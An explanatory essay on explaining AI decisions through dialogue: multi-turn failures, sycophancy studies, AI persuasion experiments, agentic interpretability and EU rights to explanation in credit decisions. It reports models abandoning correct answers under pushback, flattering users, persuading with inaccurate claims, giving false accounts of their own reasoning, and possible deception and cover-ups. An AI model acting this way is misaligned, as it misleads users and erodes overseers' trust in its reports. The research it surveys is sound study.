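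The clarification figure needs care because it compares the models with their own users, who clarified in 6% of their messages while the models clarified in 2%. People who played assistants also clarified in only 2% of theirs. The rate of corrections is better evidence that the models should have asked more. Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to a language model, compared with 3% when the assistant was a person. This comparison is also rough, because the tasks in the two collections differed.

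The models tended to cover several possibilities at once instead of asking. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for people playing assistants. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In the ChatGPT records, the chance that a user's message tried to fix a problem was 12% at the start, but 30% if their previous message had also tried to fix one.

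The researchers used these records to build a test of 1,740 opening messages. Some are too vague to answer, such as "I need to remove a heart", and others need no clarifying question. The models they tried, from 2024 and early 2025, handled 96% of the clear messages properly but asked the right kind of question for only 2% of the vague ones. A small model scored 54% overall, compared with an average of 23%, when a separate program predicted which messages would cause trouble and prompted it to ask. Models therefore seem able to ask good questions but poor at recognising when to ask them.

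The larger size of newer models doesn't automatically make them better at conversation. *NC-Bench* (2026) tested small open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 on basic conversational skills. One model with 3 billion parameters scored highest on the basic set (91.1%) but lowest on the complex set (62.2%). Two other models scored 5% and 30% on the basic set's "repeat" tasks.

### Details that arrive one at a time

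Without clarifying questions, a model's response has to rely on guesses, and a wrong guess can persist. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect of this by splitting ordinary test questions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time.

In one of their examples, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. When the problem is split across several messages, the user mentions the melting last. A model that answers before that message will give 3 hours, and will then have to discard that answer rather than adjust it.

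The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and solving arithmetic problems. When a request was split across several messages, every model did worse, and performance fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1 wrote a correct database query 93% of the time when it got the whole request at once, but 46% of the time when it got the request in pieces. Listing all the pieces in one message brought scores back to about 95% of the original, so rewording the request caused little of the drop.

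The models lost little ability. The score a model reached in its best 10% of attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst attempts at the same question more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too soon, filled in missing details with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers.

One remedy only partly undid the harm from those earlier answers. After the conversation, the simulated user repeated every detail in a single message, and GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. It had scored 93.0% when it got the details at the start. It had all the information in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have made the answers worse. Users may do better to start a new chat than to keep correcting the old one.

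The simulation isn't typical of real conversations, since few people reveal a request in so many small pieces. But in a smaller experiment with two models, two pieces were enough to cause the problem. Laban's team later repeated the main test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank only from 39% to 33%, though some models lost 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

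Other results show that the size and cause of the loss vary. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) split up 750 questions that each require several facts to answer. The loss was widespread, but for some systems much of it appeared as soon as the researchers reworded the question as clues, before any conversation began. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's answers scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the next. Patients' follow-up questions may be harder, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone.

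A model should also resist incorrect suggestions from users. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that larger models usually kept a correct medical answer when a simulated user kept suggesting wrong ones, but were much worse at continuing to decline to answer when no option was right. A patient who keeps proposing diagnoses might therefore get the model to accept one of them.

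The most direct evidence on correction comes from *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), which tested frontier models in conversations where users clarified a request, rejected an answer or changed what they wanted. The models did worse than when they received the final request in a single message, and the gap could persist or grow in longer conversations. As of late 2026, a user's correction doesn't reliably change what the best language models do, even within the same conversation.

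### Correcting a wrong reason

Correcting a model in a chat normally doesn't change its weights, so the next user may see the same mistake. *Explanatory interactive learning* is meant to make corrections last. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) proposed a system that shows a person its prediction for a new example and an explanation from LIME. The person can then correct the answer, the explanation or both.

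Suppose a model correctly labels a photo "wolf" but highlights the snow as its reason. Ordinary feedback would confirm the answer and reinforce the mistake. In one method, the user marks the snow as irrelevant, and the program makes copies of the photo that change the marked area but keep the label "wolf". With enough of these copies in the training data, snow becomes less useful for predicting the label. The method works with any kind of model because it changes only the training data.

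Another method puts the correction into the training objective. It comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

prediction error + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · gₙᵢ)²

Here gₙᵢ measures how strongly the model's output for photo n responds to a small change in pixel i. Aₙᵢ is 1 if the user marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 if not, so the model is penalized only for relying on pixels the user marked. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

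In a made-up example, λ is 1 and the user has marked a single patch of snow. A model that relies on the snow has a prediction error of 0.20 and a response to the snow of 0.8, so its total is 0.20 + 0.8² = 0.84. A model that relies on the animal has a larger error of 0.35 but a response to the snow of 0.1, so its total is 0.35 + 0.1² = 0.36. Training now favors the second model because its total is lower, although it fits the original photos less well.

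*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations* (Schramowski et al., 2020) applied this approach to a real scientific problem, detecting disease in sugar beet leaves. The network was accurate, but its explanations showed that it often relied on the nutrient gel around the leaf tissue. After an expert marked the gel as irrelevant and the researchers retrained the network with the penalty, its explanations focused on the leaf.

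This comes close to what the eye doctor in the TCAV study wanted, and it lasts longer than overwriting a value in a concept bottleneck model. But it can correct only the reasons that the explanation method reveals. The penalty covers small changes around the training photos, so a network might satisfy it and still respond when the snow disappears completely.

The method also depends on the person being right. If an expert wrongly marked a real symptom as irrelevant, training would push the network to ignore it. The method gives the network no way to show the expert evidence against the correction, such as ten patients for whom that symptom was the only sign of disease.

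### Building an explanation together

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explanation as a Social Practice* that the explainer and the listener construct an explanation together. The explainer watches for signs of understanding (*monitoring*) and adjusts the help accordingly (*scaffolding*), while the listener steers by asking, objecting or showing what is still unclear. On this view, a system that waits for questions and answers them, as TalkToModel does, does only half of the explainer's job.

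In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can construct explanations jointly with people. Participants discussed a topic with a model, which in one condition was instructed to do this, and took tests of their understanding before and after. The model did some of what a good explainer does, such as asking questions to check understanding, which kept people engaged and could help them learn. It was much less able to track what a person currently understood and adjust its explanation. This fits the results on grounding acts, where an instruction led to more questions but did not much improve their timing.

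DARPA's Communicating with Computers programme, which began in 2015, approached the problem through collaborative tasks. One project produced Diana, an animated figure that builds with virtual blocks by following a person's speech and gestures. Diana can ask which block the person is pointing at. Another project recorded 509 conversations between pairs of people playing Minecraft, in which one player knew what to build and the other placed the blocks. Later programs designed to take the builder's role reproduced only a small share of the human builders' moves.

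These systems came closer to two-way exchange than most explanation tools, because either party could discover a misunderstanding and raise it. But they did this in tiny worlds, where there was little to misunderstand and a misplaced block was easy to see. A wrong belief about why a loan model rejected an applicant is much harder to notice.

### The model as teacher

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed giving the model more of the initiative. Their paper, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, defines *agentic interpretability* as a conversation in which a language model actively helps a person understand it. The model works out what the person knows and where they are confused. It might then offer an explanation nobody requested, or suggest what to look at next.

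Kim and colleagues mainly hope that people could use models to learn things no human knows yet. In earlier work, chess grandmasters learned ideas taken from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person. Kim and colleagues propose a version that can talk, though they report no experiment. It could work out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, invent a name for a new idea and set puzzles that lead up to it.

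They admit that explanatory dialogue would be hard to evaluate, because the person's replies are part of the method and no two conversations will be the same. Unlike a highlighted photo, a conversation also leaves nothing that other people can inspect. They suggest that the model write a summary at the end, but an auditor would still have to check the summary against something else.

The term has since taken on a different meaning. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) develops simple models that AI agents can read easily, and leaves open whether people can read them too.

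An obvious objection is that a model that can't be trusted is a poor teacher. A deceptive model that could predict its user's beliefs well could also predict which lies the user would accept. Kim and colleagues concede most of this. They accept that conversation may miss important behaviour, and for high-stakes work such as looking for hidden goals, they recommend methods that inspect a model's internals. But they argue that the most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception at the time of writing, so people should use this period to learn as much as they can. That argument has weakened since 2025, because Anthropic's interpretability team now lists rule-breaking and attempted cover-ups by models among its reasons for changing its approach.

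The objection also holds without any intent to deceive. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it does addition, and even a patient, well-adapted lesson based on that account would leave the student with a wrong idea of how the model adds. The loan study gives another reason for caution, since the GPT-4 chat was the most flexible conversation but was associated with the worst understanding of which features mattered.

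Kim and colleagues' more interesting reply is "open-model surgery", in which researchers would question a model while changing its activations, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence it doesn't control. They also think long questioning alone would make a false story hard to maintain, as in a police interrogation.

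Questioning a model while researchers alter it would be a much better test than conversation alone, because the researchers could compare each answer with what they had just done. But an honest model can fail this test, since Claude sometimes made up a reason for a word that Lindsey had planted in its answer. An answer that contradicted what the researchers had done would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't show that the model was lying.

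## What still makes the dialogue unequal?

In an equal dialogue, each party should accept good objections and reject bad ones. Language models often fail to act on good corrections from users. They also follow bad corrections, and a user may not notice, because the model's output now agrees with them.

### Giving in to a wrong objection

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. The basic test is to let a model answer a question, object without giving a reason, and count how often the model changes its answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that in a 2024 study by Laban's team, models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

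Newer models vary a lot. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), three models answered a set of questions and then got the reply "You are wrong!"

| | Right before | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers fixed | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 14 | 11 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 30 | 11 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 93 | 11 | 49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 71% of its correct answers, while GPT-5.2 abandoned 23%. The two models started out about equally accurate, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain Claude's result.

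The newest models do better, at least in engineering. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests how models judge correct solutions to problems about the forces in a structure when the user wrongly disputes those solutions. Commercial models rejected the correct solution to 12.4% of the problems they had solved themselves. The rate ranged from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. These problems have answers that a model can calculate, so the results may not carry over to questions of judgement.

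A change of answer isn't always a fault. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes *regressive* sycophancy, where a model moves from a right answer to a wrong one, from *progressive* sycophancy, where it moves from wrong to right. Sycophancy is an odd name for the second kind, but a model that gives in to everybody will sometimes end up right.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays with eleven leading models, comparing each conversation with a copy that left out the user's objection. The models' rankings when the user asserted the opposite answer were almost unrelated to their rankings when the user only expressed doubt. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A single sycophancy score would hide this difference, which is the one that matters most to someone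 trying to correct a mistake.

Models seem to need space to reason before they answer an objection. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that objections with no content made models drop right answers to short factual questions but didn't help them correct wrong ones. However, *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such objections can raise accuracy if the model is allowed to write a longer reply before giving its answer. Both findings could be right, because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a date it never learned.

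Preference training is part of the cause of sycophancy, because raters tend to like answers that agree with them. It also seems to discourage clarifying questions. Developers can reduce sycophancy by training models further on simple artificial examples. Researchers have also tried subtracting the direction for sycophancy from a model's activations, but *Room to Reconsider* cites evidence that this makes the model less willing to agree with users who are right, which would make it harder to correct.

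*Room to Reconsider* also cites studies in which models gave in to the user even though the correct answer often remained in their intermediate activations. If the user then asks why the answer changed, the model will probably argue for the new answer, which would be another false explanation of its own behaviour.

### Advice that takes the user's side

People also ask chatbots about their own conduct, and these questions often have no correct answer for the chatbot to abandon. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *social sycophancy*, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. In one of their examples, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was wrong. The top human reply on Reddit explained that visitors to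 such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. This figure doesn't show the typical gap between people and machines, because the researchers chose only posts that readers had condemned, which set the human figure at zero. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the writer's action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

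The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported two of them in a preprint with the same title. In the first two experiments, people imagined being someone whom readers had blamed in a conflict, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Participants in all three experiments rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

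| | Felt more in the right by | Less willing to repair by |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 1.04 | 0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, but a single chat still produced them. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because readers often took them as approval. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gap came from approval and how much from disapproval. Critical replies may have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been with no advice.

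People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return. They often called the approving models "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much, so labelling AI advice is unlikely to solve the problem.

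Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before a model's release, and developers to train for more than immediate satisfaction. Developers clearly have some control over sycophancy. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared more recent models, using other language models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the least sycophantic, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high scores. But a developer that makes its model less flattering risks losing users to a competitor that doesn't.

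The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The same habit would spoil explanations of decisions. An applicant who believes a bank refused her out of prejudice might hear that her suspicion is understandable, when the useful answer is that the bank has the wrong address history on file.

### More persuasive than debating champions

A system that gives in too easily can still influence people too much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with skilled, strongly motivated human persuaders. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political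 topic.

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They had voted on which policies to argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
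| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old chats. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

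The models' main advantage seems to be how much they can write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per chat also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, this number closely predicted how far people changed their minds, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

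People were also very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones.

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that what makes a model more persuasive can also make it less accurate. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. But with that instruction, only 62% of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions overall, 29.7% of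 claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

The false claims were probably a side effect, not the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 factual claims on a narrow subject may run out of true ones.

These chats were about politics, and the models were instructed to persuade, whereas a bank would presumably ask its system to explain. The effects also faded. In the 2026 study, the shift from talking to an AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. That is some comfort, but someone deciding whether to appeal against a refusal usually has only weeks to do it.

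Persuasion isn't a fault in itself, because an explanation should change people's minds too. But a faithful explanation of a bad decision ought to make people less willing to accept it, as the asthma graph did for the pneumonia model. A long stream of claims may instead make people more willing to accept any decision, good or bad. The loan study found something similar without any instruction to persuade. The people who chatted with GPT-4 were the most likely to give up a right answer when the system was wrong.

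Researchers who test explanations should therefore report separately how often people accept right decisions and how often they accept wrong ones. An explanation that raises both rates is persuading people more than it is helping them tell right decisions from wrong ones.

Capping the length of replies is the only remedy in these studies that closed the gap. A 50-word reply also fits the finding that people expect only one or two causes. The cap need not conflict with the advice to give models room to reconsider, because a model can reason at length and then show the user a short answer. The full reasoning should stay available to anyone who wants to check it.

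### Chess ideas without names

A doctor can ask whether asthma affected a prediction because there is a word for asthma. A model may also rely on patterns that nobody has named, and people can't easily ask about those.

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players didn't have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, as TCAV does. But TCAV starts from examples that a person has collected, so it can only test for concepts people already have.

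Schut and colleagues started instead from AlphaZero's own choices. In a given position, they compared the line of play it preferred with a worse line that it had considered. They then searched for a simple direction v that satisfied, at each step of the two lines,

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ is the activations on the preferred line and z⁻ those on the worse one. Such a direction might represent the reason for the choice, or it might be an accident of the numbers, so the researchers filtered the results in two ways:

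- **Teachability.** They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept strongly, and kept the concept if this helped it choose AlphaZero's moves in other such positions.
- **Novelty.** They compared the concept with patterns in human games and in AlphaZero's games, and kept it if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better.

Four top grandmasters then worked on positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They first tried some alone, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally tried new ones, on which all four did better.

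This is encouraging but weak evidence. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by luck one time in 16. Practice on difficult positions might have helped regardless of which concept was taught, and four players are too few to split into a taught group and a comparison group. Grandmasters can also see the point of a surprising move without an explanation, which most people can't do in any field.

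It is also hard to know whether the players learned the same idea that AlphaZero uses. Solving new positions is a fair examination of understanding, the kind Walton wanted at the end of an explanation. But a player could find the right move for a different reason, and because the idea has no name, nobody can ask about it directly.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent words for this purpose. They think people and models divide up the world differently, so existing words will often fail to describe what a model is doing. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

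In a proof-of-concept experiment, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. Both controls are useful, but people already understand length and variety. The experiment taught the model human concepts and left open the harder problem of teaching people the model's own concepts.

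A word alone wouldn't do that. People usually agree on what to call an unfamiliar thing by trying out descriptions on each other, as the pairs who described abstract figures did. A grandmaster and a chess program could perhaps do the same by pointing to positions and asking whether each was an example. This takes time and expertise, and a loan applicant can't be expected to learn a new concept before she can object to a refusal. For such decisions, it may be better to use only models whose reasons can be given in ordinary words, even if they are slightly less accurate.

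### Who can change the decision?

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She asked for an explanation, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court as case C-203/22.

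The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company has to describe the procedure and principles it applied in practice, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. In effect, the explanation must be faithful to the procedure the company used, and a plausible account of a different one would not be enough.

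The company doesn't have to disclose its algorithm, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains, and a formula alone would not satisfy the court. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or public authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

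Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* summarises it as a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly serious way. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including judging people's creditworthiness. The organisation that uses the system, not its developer, has to provide the explanation.

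On a plain reading, this right, set out in Article 86 of the Act, has applied since 2 August 2026, though the date is less clear than it should be. In 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for these systems from that date to 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Provisions that the EU did not postpone apply from the original date, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

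However, the postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk and require developers to give a system's users the information they need to explain it. A bank could argue that until December 2027 no system formally counts as high-risk, or that it can't explain what its supplier hasn't told it. Courts may have to settle this. In the meantime, an applicant is safer relying on the right under the GDPR.

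Current methods can supply much of what the court asked for. A bank could rerun its model with a changed file and tell the refused loan applicant that a longer time at her address would have got her the loan. This answer is faithful because it comes from the model. A SHAP score would be less suitable because it doesn't show what would have reversed the decision.

If a language model makes the decision, the same file can get different answers, so the bank needs to take more care. It might run each version 100 times and find that the model rejects her real file 80 times and the changed one 30 times. It shouldn't rely on the reasons the model writes, because they can leave out whatever decided the case.

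An accurate answer of this kind can still be unhelpful. More than one change would have got the applicant her loan, and the bank chooses which to mention. If it tells her only that lower debts would have been enough, she won't learn that her file wrongly records a move when the council had only renamed her street. She needs to be able to ask about the other factors. This kind of answer also doesn't justify the rule, because it can show that a recent move lowers an applicant's score but not why moving should make anyone a worse borrower.

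Neither right to an explanation entitles her to a new decision. For that she needs other parts of the GDPR, which let people have incorrect data corrected and, where a decision was fully automated, contest it and have a person review it. The reviewer may simply accept the system's answer, as people in the loan study often did. A bank could also let a language model handle objections, but a sycophantic model would favour the applicants who pushed hardest, and a persuasive one might talk people with a good case out of appealing.

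Knowledge and the power to act can also belong to different companies. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet made the assessment and the phone operator refused the contract. Dun & Bradstreet could explain the assessment, but only the operator could have changed the decision, and it could have done so without knowing how the assessment worked.

Even a successful objection usually corrects only one file. If the bank's records show everyone on the renamed street as having just moved, her neighbours will keep losing points until someone corrects the whole street's records.
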